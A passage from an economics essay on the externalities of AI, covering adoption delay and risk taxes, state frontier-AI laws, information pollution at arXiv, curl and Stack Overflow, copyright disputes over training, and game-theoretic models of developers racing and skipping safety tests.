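If there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger exists, and the disaster would then take 20 years on average to appear, 20 years without a disaster lower that chance to about 8 per cent, and 40 years lower it to about 3 per cent. Industries where misuse would do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and those where it would do the most should wait.

In one of their illustrations, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. The better technology should spread more slowly partly because they assume that a more capable system does more damage when someone misuses it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a few years of delay lose a smaller share of it. If the possible damage is small compared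 with what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each industry, based on how much harm falls on outsiders and how likely the use is to be irreversible. A single rate can slow adoption without changing which industries adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which may be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax high enough to delay that use would also delay many harmless ones. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the most dangerous uses is better than no regulation, and that combining a ban with a tax can do better than either alone.

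Their case for delay depends on the danger becoming clear with time alone. If people learn about harm mainly by using a system, waiting teaches them little. Gans's paper on the speed of adoption finds that learning from use can justify faster adoption if people can later stop. A trial is a compromise, since it produces evidence while exposing few people.

### What current laws resemble

None of the main American state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) taxes risk or requires approval before release. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours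 to report incidents.

These laws require disclosure. Incident reports provide some of the evidence a trial would produce, but only after release, and the laws do not make a model's continued use depend on that evidence. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report or publish. The fine does not rise with the harm a model might do, so it is not a Pigouvian tax.

Weil and Arnold argue that transparency cannot by itself give firms a reason to be safe. They compare it with climate science, where decades of public evidence about the damage from fossil fuels did not make producers pay for it. But disclosure can help liability and insurance work. A court can use a published framework as a standard for judging a developer's care, and an insurer can check it before setting a premium.

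Illinois goes further and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit resembles an insurer's inspection, so it could help move the market from the last row of the insurance table towards the second. But unless the developer pays a premium that depends on the result, a good audit doesn't directly save it any money. A developer can also release a new model without waiting for the annual audit, so the audit is not the same as approval.

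The European Union's AI Act is closer to the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. It bans some uses and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision before full release. Britain introduced sandboxes for financial regulation in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have now adopted them. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast the European approach with the American reliance on lawsuits after harm occurs, which suits cases where developers understand the risks better than regulators do and courts can make developers pay.

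Ball, who imagined the $5 trillion cyberattack, proposes a voluntary form of approval in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would no longer be liable in tort when customers misuse its models, which would give developers a strong reason to join. The certifiers could update their standards faster than a government agency could.

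But under such an exemption, as under a negligence rule, liability would no longer encourage precautions beyond the standard. Weil and Arnold object to exemptions of this kind because nobody yet knows which precautions are enough. Insurance would not encourage extra precautions either, because an exempt developer would have no claims to insure against. The certifiers would also compete for customers, and developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, so the outcome would depend heavily on how strictly the government supervised the certifiers.

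## Information pollution taken apart

People use "information pollution" for almost any harm that arises when machines make text and images nearly free to produce. Some of these harms are externalities. When someone has to read an unwanted paper, for example, they lose time that nobody else gains. But the phrase also covers a novelist's lost sales, which may be a transfer to readers who spend less, and the harm a student does to himself by letting a chatbot do his homework. A single tax on AI text would treat all of these alike.

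### Papers that someone has to read

arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check what arrives. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers, and that other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

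An author ignores the delay he causes everyone behind him in the queue, as a driver does on Knight's narrow road. Nobody gains the lost time, so the harm is a technological externality.

The effort of writing papers used to keep the submission queue short. Suppose a thin paper is worth $100 to its author and nothing to anyone else, and takes up $150 worth of moderators' and other authors' time. When writing it took $1,000 worth of work, the author didn't write it. If AI cuts that to $20, he submits it and gains $80, while society has a net loss of $70. A $150 submission charge would stop him but would hardly deter someone whose paper was worth $5,000.

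The number of submissions does not measure this waste, because AI also helps people do real research faster and arXiv's intake had already doubled in the eight years to 2024. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) reports that scientific publishing grew by about 47 per cent between 2016 and 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT. Better evidence comes from the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release. Lawford (2026) notes in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without review.

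A penalty for fault can deal with some information pollution. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. A penalty suits this case because the author is known, the evidence is in the paper, and the author could have checked the output more easily than anyone else. But a dull paper with genuine references breaks no rule and takes just as long to read.

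### A cap or a fee

On 1 October, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Submissions that month still rose about 4 per cent from September, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total can keep growing under a per-person cap as long as more people submit. It might have been higher without the cap, so the record doesn't prove that the cap failed.

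Lawford compares a cap with a fee that produces the same number of papers. Suppose each author has M papers ready, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit only K of them. If authors can rank their own work, the average quality of what they send is

1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1))

With ten papers and two slots per author, the average quality of the papers sent is 0.86. A fee that brought in the same number of papers would lead authors to send only those better than 0.8, for an average of 0.90. The fee does better because the number each author sends can vary with how many excellent papers they have, from none to three or more.

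The result changes if the fee weighs more heavily on some authors than others. In the last row of the table, it weighs 46 per cent more on half of them than on the other half, perhaps because they have smaller grants. These authors send only papers better than 0.95, while the others send everything better than 0.65.

| Rule | Papers sent per author | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 0.50 |
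| Cap of two | 2 | 0.86 |
| Fee that weighs equally on everyone | 2 on average | 0.90 |
| Fee that weighs more on half of authors | 3.5 or 0.5 on average | 0.84 |

The problem with the fee gets worse when papers are plentiful, because the fee has to rise to keep total submissions down. If the fee burdens half of authors twice as much as the rest, that half stops submitting altogether once every author has eight papers ready.

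Lawford's case for a cap depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best, and there is some evidence that they do. At one large machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are much worse at judging absolute quality. At another conference, which accepted about a quarter of papers, the typical author put their paper's chance of acceptance at 70 per cent.

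He also treats the number of papers as given. We can't tell from a cap whether two a month is the right number, but a fee equal to the cost of handling a paper lets each author decide whether another one is worth the fee. A fee also wastes less than a queue, because someone receives the money.

Economics journals have charged for submission for years. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 journals do, including 68 per cent of the top fifty and 2 per cent of the bottom fifty, and that the median fee is $143. But he warns that a fee can shorten one journal's queue by lengthening another's. If a rejected author tries again with probability r, and there are five journals to try, each paper generates

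1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴

submissions. That comes to 1.94 when r is one half and 5 when nobody gives up. A fee saves reviewers' time overall only if some authors stop sooner or go to journals that ask for fewer reports.

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap for other reasons. She points out that it counts only the person who submits a paper, so a paper mill, a business that sells fake research, can rotate submitters. The cap also applies to every field, although submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while those elsewhere roughly doubled. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years' work has to hold one back. She would prefer that authors attach their data and code for software to check, and that papers without them go to the slow queue.

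She also complains that rejected papers use up a slot. arXiv has the better argument here, because moderators spend time on a paper whether or not they accept it. arXiv could solve her laboratory's problem by keeping two free papers a month and charging for each extra one what it costs to handle. This would not price out occasional authors, and a productive group could pay. *California Management Review* has already combined caps with a fee, which it introduced in September 2026 after finding its caps insufficient.

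### Bug reports that turn out to be correct

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. It used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Then chatbots began to produce reports that described crashes that never happened in functions that did not exist. LINUX.ORG.RU (2026), a Russian software news site, reports that the share of confirmed flaws fell from over 15 per cent to under 5. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried banning people who sent such reports, but they could open a new account the next day. He ended the rewards in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that the money gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

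False bug reports are a simple externality, and a deposit would suit them better than a lawsuit over an hour of someone's time. Suppose a false report wastes $200 of the team's time, and reporters must deposit $200, which they get back if the bug is real. A reporter with a 5 per cent chance of being right expects to lose $190, and one with an 80 per cent chance expects to lose $40.

By autumn the reports had become accurate and more numerous. Stenberg mentions about ten a day in the weekly log for 24 October 2026. In slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better ones take longer. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the team can't stop reading them because the flaws are real and ignoring them would leave users exposed.

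A deposit would not reduce this load, because nearly everyone would get it back. A fee could do harm, because charging reporters for the maintainers' time without rewarding them for the benefit to users would discourage reports worth having. A report that takes $400 of maintainers' time and saves users $2,000, for example, produces a net gain of $1,600. It makes more sense to pay the maintainers, and the obvious contributors are the companies that build curl into their products without paying for it.

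Meanwhile the team has looked for ways to save time. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people should report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Several people often run the same tools and find the same flaw, so public reporting may also reduce duplicates, which are pure waste. The project also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they used AI. It is right to apply the limit to everyone, since a bad proposal takes up the same time whoever wrote it.

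AI companies can take on part of the work too. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl signed up for a free Anthropic service and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them rated low severity. Each came with a way to reproduce the flaw, and many included a suggested fix. The fixes may help less than expected, because repairing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Most of the time goes into deciding whether a bug threatens anyone's security, and Stenberg thinks AI is still weak at that.

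### Fakes and the loss of trust

A false claim can hurt someone who has never used an AI system. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and Walters could not show any damage. Defamation law fits such cases in principle, because there is one victim and one known source. It helps little when the source is anonymous, or when a million people each lose 50 cents' worth of time to the same hoax.

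Fraud is partly a transfer. In 2024, criminals used a video call with convincing deepfakes of real colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. The criminals gained what Arup lost, but as the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967, theft also wastes whatever thieves spend on stealing and everyone else spends on locks. AI makes attempts cheap. If one call in a hundred brings in $2,000, a caller expects $20 from each, so he won't make calls that cost him $50 each but will make as many as he can at $1. Every firm then has to check its own managers' instructions, including the genuine ones. Fraud law already makes thieves return the whole sum, and this is right even though most of it is a transfer, because stealing would otherwise be profitable, but the law has difficulty catching them.

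Fake warnings can lead people to ignore honest senders too. Suppose a household gets ten real flood warnings a year. Acting on a real one saves it $100, and acting on a fake wastes $20. With no fakes, the warnings are worth $1,000 a year. Each fake reduces that value by $20, and once there are more than 50, the household does best to ignore every warning. It then loses the full $1,000, and the sender of the real warnings cannot prevent this by being more accurate.

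In a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) showed some readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers trusted the news, including the newspaper, less by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Yet they visited its site 2.5 per cent more often in the following days, and fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later. Distrust made a reliable source more valuable, so a newspaper with an established reputation may recover some of its loss, but an unknown honest writer has no such reputation to draw on.

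Politicians can also exploit doubt by dismissing true stories as fake, and the benefit they get is called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 Americans. Calling a scandal fake won back some support when it was reported in text but largely failed when there was video. They ran the experiments before convincing fake video was common, so the video result may not last.

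Columbia University researchers checked 2.5 million biomedical papers and found invented references in about one in 2,828 papers from 2023 and one in 277 from the first weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold but was still below half a per cent.

The evidence that information pollution harms elections is weaker than the fears suggest. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) calls the evidence on how social media affects political attitudes and voting ambiguous, though it cites research linking extreme content online to acts of hate.

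Political lies are also the hardest to address through liability. Weil counts political disinformation among the harms that courts cannot compensate, and American free speech law protects much of it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they could also deter parody and satire. It adds that "misleading" is very hard to define objectively and apolitically. A tax on falsehood would need such a definition and would have to apply it to every sentence.

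Narrower laws avoid the problem by protecting identifiable victims. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. For everything else, helping honest senders prove who they are is more practical. Provenance labels are records attached to a file that show where it came from, and California's AI Transparency Act requires AI developers to support them. In the flood example, an unforgeable signature would restore the full $1,000 however many fakes arrived. A label doesn't prove that a file's content is true, and an unlabelled photograph may still be genuine, but using labels does not require a court or a regulator to decide what is true.

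### Harm that users do to themselves

In economics, an internality is a cost that people impose on their future selves and fail to take into account. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured one among nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students who practised without one. On a later exam taken without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it, but they did not think they had learned less.

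That mistake makes the harm an internality. A student who understood the harm and still preferred a free evening would be making a choice, perhaps a poor one, but no one else would have grounds for complaint. The case also differs from the bystander's because the same person gains and loses from the chatbot.

A tax could work in theory. If a student overlooks $3 of lost learning in each session, a $3 charge would make him act as though he had counted it. But an accountant who will never sit another exam would pay it too. Better design greatly reduced the lost learning. A second group of students used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had no chatbot. Schools can choose such a version, and students who know about the result have a reason to ask for it.

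Some harms that seem to come from weak will are partly externalities. Beraja and Yuchtman cite some research that describes social media as an addiction and some that describes it as a trap. An addicted user would be better off leaving alone, while a trapped user would be better off only if her friends left too, so each person who stays gives the others more to lose by leaving. A phone reminder may help an addicted user, but trapped users have to act together, as some parents do when they agree to delay buying smartphones for their children.

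### Answers that nobody posts

A programmer who solves a hard problem and posts the answer helps strangers for years. If she gets the answer privately from a chatbot instead, she saves an afternoon but posts nothing for them to use. Suppose solving the problem herself is worth $10 to her, after counting her time, and asking a chatbot is worth $55. If a hundred other people would each have gained $1 from her posted answer, and the chatbot can't help them without it, they lose $100 in total while she gains $45, so society is $55 worse off.

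Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) modeled what happens when everyone does this. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and each makes the other more useful. People learn about their own situation through effort, which also adds a little to the shared knowledge. AI agents that give personal advice replace that effort, so the shared knowledge stops growing.

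A simple example shows how this can feed on itself. Suppose a fifth of a community's answers go out of date each year, and members replace them with the same number of new ones. Members add answers in proportion to the stock because a larger stock gives them more to build on. If chatbots halve the rate at which they contribute, the community loses a fifth of its answers each year and adds only a tenth, so the stock shrinks by 10 per cent a year and never settles at a lower level. If the number of new answers instead fell to half its original level and stayed there, the stock would level off at half its old size.

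Acemoglu and his co-authors find that general knowledge can disappear in this way if people cut their effort sharply and AI advice is accurate enough. Welfare first rises with the accuracy of the advice and can then fall, so the best accuracy in the model is less than perfect. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always help.

Their model makes the important assumption that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. But Anthropic's scanner found real flaws in curl, which were reported to the people who could fix them. If AI systems publish enough of what they find, the stock of shared knowledge can grow even while people contribute less. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) also argues that collapse is not guaranteed, and draws the same practical lesson about pooling human knowledge that others have checked.

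The best-known data come from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. Experienced users posted less too, and the average quality of posts, as rated by other users, did not change. This suggests that the site lost more than easy or repeated questions, whose disappearance alone would have mattered little. The site's traffic had been declining before ChatGPT, so its later fall to a small fraction of its peak cannot all be due to AI.

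Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) found no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

Nobody could sue over this, because the programmer has no duty to share her solution and the strangers will never know what they missed. The harm is the loss of a benefit she used to give away, so the matching remedy is a subsidy. Governments could pay for public manuals, open databases and the people who check them. Chatbot companies could ask users for permission to publish a solved problem, which would take almost no extra work. They could also pay for the answers they train on, but paying the site will keep contributors posting only if some of the money reaches them.

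### Books that compete with their sources

Authors complain instead that AI systems trained on their books now produce substitutes for those books. If this is ordinary competition, their loss is a transfer through prices, like the translator's. Two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling within two days of each other in June 2025, disagreed about whether it is ordinary competition.

Judge William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared training an AI model to teaching schoolchildren to write. The children may grow up to write competing books, he reasoned, but copyright does not protect authors from competition. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. A model can flood a market with books much faster than people can, and he thought this could remove the incentive to write that copyright exists to protect. Under this theory, called market dilution, AI books can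 harm human authors without copying a sentence from them. Chhabria expected little harm to an established name like Agatha Christie, but worried that the next Christie might never sell enough books to keep writing.

Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had given him almost no evidence of dilution. The US Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in a draft report the month before, while admitting that it was new. Neither judge's view binds other courts.

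Chhabria was right that incentives matter, but lost sales do not show that incentives have become too weak. Suppose a gardening guide takes $40,000 of an author's time and is worth $10 to each of 10,000 readers. Without AI, she can charge up to $10 and earn $100,000. Now a free AI guide worth $7 to each reader appears. She can charge at most $3 for hers, which brings in $30,000, so she does not write it. That is efficient, because her guide would have added only $30,000 of value for $40,000 of work.

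The calculation changes if the AI guide depends on hers. Suppose hers would be the first to describe a new pest, and that AI systems trained on it would give their own users another $20,000 of benefit. Her guide would then be worth $50,000 and should exist. But she would still earn no more than $30,000, and less if chatbots repeated her discovery soon after publication. The other $20,000 is a technological externality, a benefit that she provides and nobody pays her for. A licence fee of a little over $10,000 would be enough to get the guide written if she could still earn the $30,000 from readers.

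Readers must also be able to tell the two guides apart before they buy. Otherwise she cannot charge even the extra $3, and a label showing who wrote the book would be worth more to her than a lawsuit.

Evidence since the ruling supports parts of both judges' views. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated work. Buyers had more choice and total sales rose, while the number of human-made images fell. This looks largely like a transfer plus some gain, though the study cannot show whether artists will stop producing the new styles that later models would learn from.

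Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) tested how closely AI can replace particular authors. Expert readers preferred short passages by trained writers to the output of ordinary chatbots. When the AI was further trained on one author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81, readers preferred its imitations. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked this kind of evidence. The passages were at most 450 words long, so the study does not show that anyone would choose an AI novel.

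Dilution is the wrong measure for correcting the externality because it counts the sales an author loses, up to $100,000 in the example, rather than the $20,000 unpaid benefit from training. It would also give her nothing if a company trained an equally good model on books whose copyright had expired, even though her sales would fall just as much. Copyright liability does have one advantage over liability for hoaxes, which is that a company's training records can show whose books it copied.

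Licensing comes closer to the right payment. Beraja and Yuchtman treat online content as a newly valuable input with unclear ownership, and expect lawsuits and regulation to settle who owns what. But the bargaining costs Coase described are high when one model learns from millions of works, most of which add almost nothing on their own. In music, collecting societies partly solve this problem by selling one licence for many composers' songs and dividing the money. A society for books would have to decide how much each book had contributed to a model, which is harder than counting how often a song plays on the radio. Where that is impractical, grants would fund new writing and reporting that AI systems and their users will learn from, even if no one can trace the benefit to a particular work.

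## Races between developers

AI developers take customers from one another as well as from authors and translators. On its own, this business stealing is a transfer, but racing also causes losses that benefit no one. Two labs may spend billions on the same discovery, and a lab in a hurry may skip safety work that would protect everyone. Rivals may then cut their own safety work to keep up.

Outsiders can benefit from a race too. Competition lowers prices, brings useful products sooner and spreads knowledge when labs publish their results. If customers value a product at $30 billion a year more than they pay for it, a race that brings it out a year sooner gives them a $30 billion gain that is not part of any developer's profits. The firms racing to automate jobs ignored a similar gain to their buyers.

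### The cost of competing for a prize

Economists often study races with a contest model that goes back to Gordon Tullock. Each of n developers spends x_i on the race, and its chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of total spending X. Its expected profit is

V · x_i/X − x_i

Another dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x_i)/X², so it keeps spending until V · (X − x_i)/X² = 1. If the developers are all alike, X = n · x, and each spends

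x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together, n developers competing for a prize worth V spend V(n − 1)/n. If the prize is $100 billion, two developers spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion in total, while five spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total. If all five spent a tenth as much, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and $72 billion would be free for other uses.

The whole $80 billion is wasted only if the spending does nothing except decide who wins. A second lab that tries a different method may succeed where the first fails. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance, the second lab raises the chance of at least one success from 50 to 75 per cent. If success is worth $200 billion to the world, that increase is worth $50 billion, twice what the lab spends in a two-way race. The second lab adds nothing to the chance of success if both use the same method and would succeed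 or fail together. A losing lab's work can also be useful later if others get to see it.

Part of the spending may be a transfer. When two labs bid a researcher's pay up from $1 million to $10 million, she gains the extra $9 million, and society loses only the work she would have done elsewhere.

A tax could reduce the duplication. If the government taxed research spending at 100%, the five developers would spend $40 billion on the race and pay the other $40 billion to the treasury, which could use it for something else. But the tax would also discourage the second lab with the different method, and officials would find it hard to tell useful attempts from copies.

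### A skipped safety test

A hypothetical developer worth $500 billion could release its model sooner by skipping a safety test. Skipping the test would raise its chance of winning a $100 billion prize by five percentage points. It would also raise the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion by 0.1 percentage points.

| | Expected change from skipping the test |
|---|---|
| Developer's winnings | +$5 billion |
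| Rivals' winnings | −$5 billion |
| Disaster losses the developer can bear | −$0.5 billion |
| Disaster losses everyone else bears | −$9.5 billion |
| Net result | −$10 billion |

The developer skips the test because doing so gains it $4.5 billion. It should be charged $10 billion for the danger, but not for the $5 billion its rivals lose. A developer that raised its chance of winning by five percentage points with a better product would take the same $5 billion from its rivals, and nobody should discourage that.

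Strict liability would not change the developer's decision, because the developer is judgment-proof. If the disaster would destroy the company anyway, liability adds no further deterrent. Damages for near misses, if any occur, could make the developer pay for some of the risk before a disaster.

If five such developers all skip the test, their chances of winning end up unchanged, so none of them gains the $5 billion. The chance of disaster rises by half a percentage point and the expected harm by $50 billion. All five would prefer that everyone test, but each still does better by skipping.

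### Pressure on rivals

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how cuts to testing spread. A company that cuts its testing improves its own expected position and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. It paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards unsafe development. Companies with lawyers and safety teams may behave differently from people playing a game.

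No court could sensibly charge the first developer for its rival's haste as well as its own. Competing is not a legal wrong, as a court held in the Gloucester schoolmasters' case of 1410, and the rival itself decided to skip the test. The court would also have to work out how fast the rival would have gone otherwise, and it is uncertain even whether one developer's haste speeds its rival up or slows it down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models three similar labs. In that model, a small slowdown by one lab leads the others to slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and to speed up if the prize is small.

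Such a charge would also be unnecessary if every developer paid for its own risk. A rival that faced a $10 billion charge for skipping the test would not skip it to win back $5 billion. The pressure does damage only because developers pay too little for the risks they create, and they pay least for the risk of the very large disasters that people fear most from a race.

### More racers and closer races

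Much of the formal work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, as described in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each team i has capability x_i and chooses a level of safety s_i. Greater safety slows the team down. The team with the highest x_i − s_i wins and builds the technology, which works with probability s_i and otherwise causes a disaster.

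Close races are the most dangerous in this model. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.6, and both consider losing as bad as a disaster. The weaker team would give up all its safety to win, so the leader has to keep its own safety just under 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is about 80 per cent. If the weaker team's capability were 0.1, the leader could keep its safety near 0.7.

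Armstrong and his co-authors also found that risk can rise when bitter rivals learn more about one another's capabilities. Emery and colleagues attribute this finding to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck also matters, a team gains less by cutting safety, and publishing everyone's capabilities is often safer than keeping them private. Teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, though they may still compete more if they discover they are close.

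Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how many firms should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

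When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm $500 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $100 billion. The winner expects to gain $80 billion and lose $100 billion, a net loss of $20 billion. But a firm that drops out while four others continue still expects to lose $100 billion. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth $16 billion on average, so it stays in if racing costs less than that and its presence does not add to the danger.

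The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), in an account of the paper, suggests that this explains why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds every firm would free each one from the need to keep up with the others. The explanation is plausible, but leaders who wanted rules that kept out new competitors would behave in much the same way.

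### How much of the haste comes from business stealing

Gan separates the motives for racing. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up. He measures danger as cumulative hazard H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), and asks how much a month's delay must reduce H before a lab will accept it. For N labs that each choose their own speed, the answer is

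N · r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. If one rule sets the same speed for all the labs, only r remains, because one of them wins the prize in any case.

With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing figure is 8.25 per cent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 points come from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other two, and the remaining 7.5 points come from business stealing.

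| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, but no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed first closes about 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates for the others, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65 per cent of the gap. This average drops to 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

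These shares come from a calibration, not from measurement. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to fit. The 7.5 is what business stealing would have to contribute for labs to race that fast. The common rule is also the one best for the labs' owners, since it leaves out customers' gains from earlier products and the deaths of people outside the companies.

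Business stealing is a transfer between labs, not a cost to society, but in the model the chance to take rivals' winnings can be the main reason a lab accepts a danger that is a cost to society. A government can therefore make a race safer by charging labs for the danger or by reducing what a lab gains from being first.

### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared as *The Suicide Region*, argues that fear of disaster does not restrain a race at all. Two countries can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. It causes a disaster with probability p, and each country then loses D, whichever of them deployed it. Otherwise the first to deploy wins a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. The payoffs are

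leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I
follower: −pD

A country faces the same expected disaster loss, pD, whether it leads or follows, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. It will deploy as soon as V exceeds I/(1 − p), however large D is. But deploying is worthwhile for the leader only if V exceeds (I + pD)/(1 − p), and for the two countries together only if V exceeds (I + 2pD)/(1 − p).

With I at $100 billion, p at 20 per cent and D at $1 trillion, a country deploys once the prize reaches $125 billion. But it expects to lose money unless the prize is at least $375 billion, and the two countries together expect to lose money unless it is at least $625 billion. The range from $125 billion to $375 billion, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as D increases.

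Tan's main remedy is a private liability that falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel. The revised version of May 2026 puts the required amount at 2D, or $2 trillion in the example, which raises the threshold for deploying to $625 billion. The developer would have to hand over the money in advance, because nobody could collect it after a global disaster. Tan accepts that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

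The required sum depends on when the developer forfeits it. 2D assumes that the developer loses the money only if disaster happens. But Tan also proposes taking the deposit from anyone who deploys without a safety certificate, even if no disaster follows. A certain loss of 2pD, or $400 billion, would have the same effect as a 20 per cent chance of losing $2 trillion. Either sum would still be too small if a disaster also hurt other countries, because the formula includes only harm to the two in the race.

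Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received 40 per cent of it, the leader would wait as long as the prize was below $625 billion, even without any liability.

The first version of the paper also claims that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of global ruin, would not stop the race. If the accident only persuades both countries that D is larger, the larger loss still cancels out. The accident can even lead a country that considers itself safer than its rival to deploy sooner. A country that puts its own risk at 20 per cent and its rival's at 25 would deploy if the prize were at least $62.5 billion. If a warning shot doubled its estimate of D to $2 trillion, it would deploy for any prize, to stop its more dangerous rival from going first.

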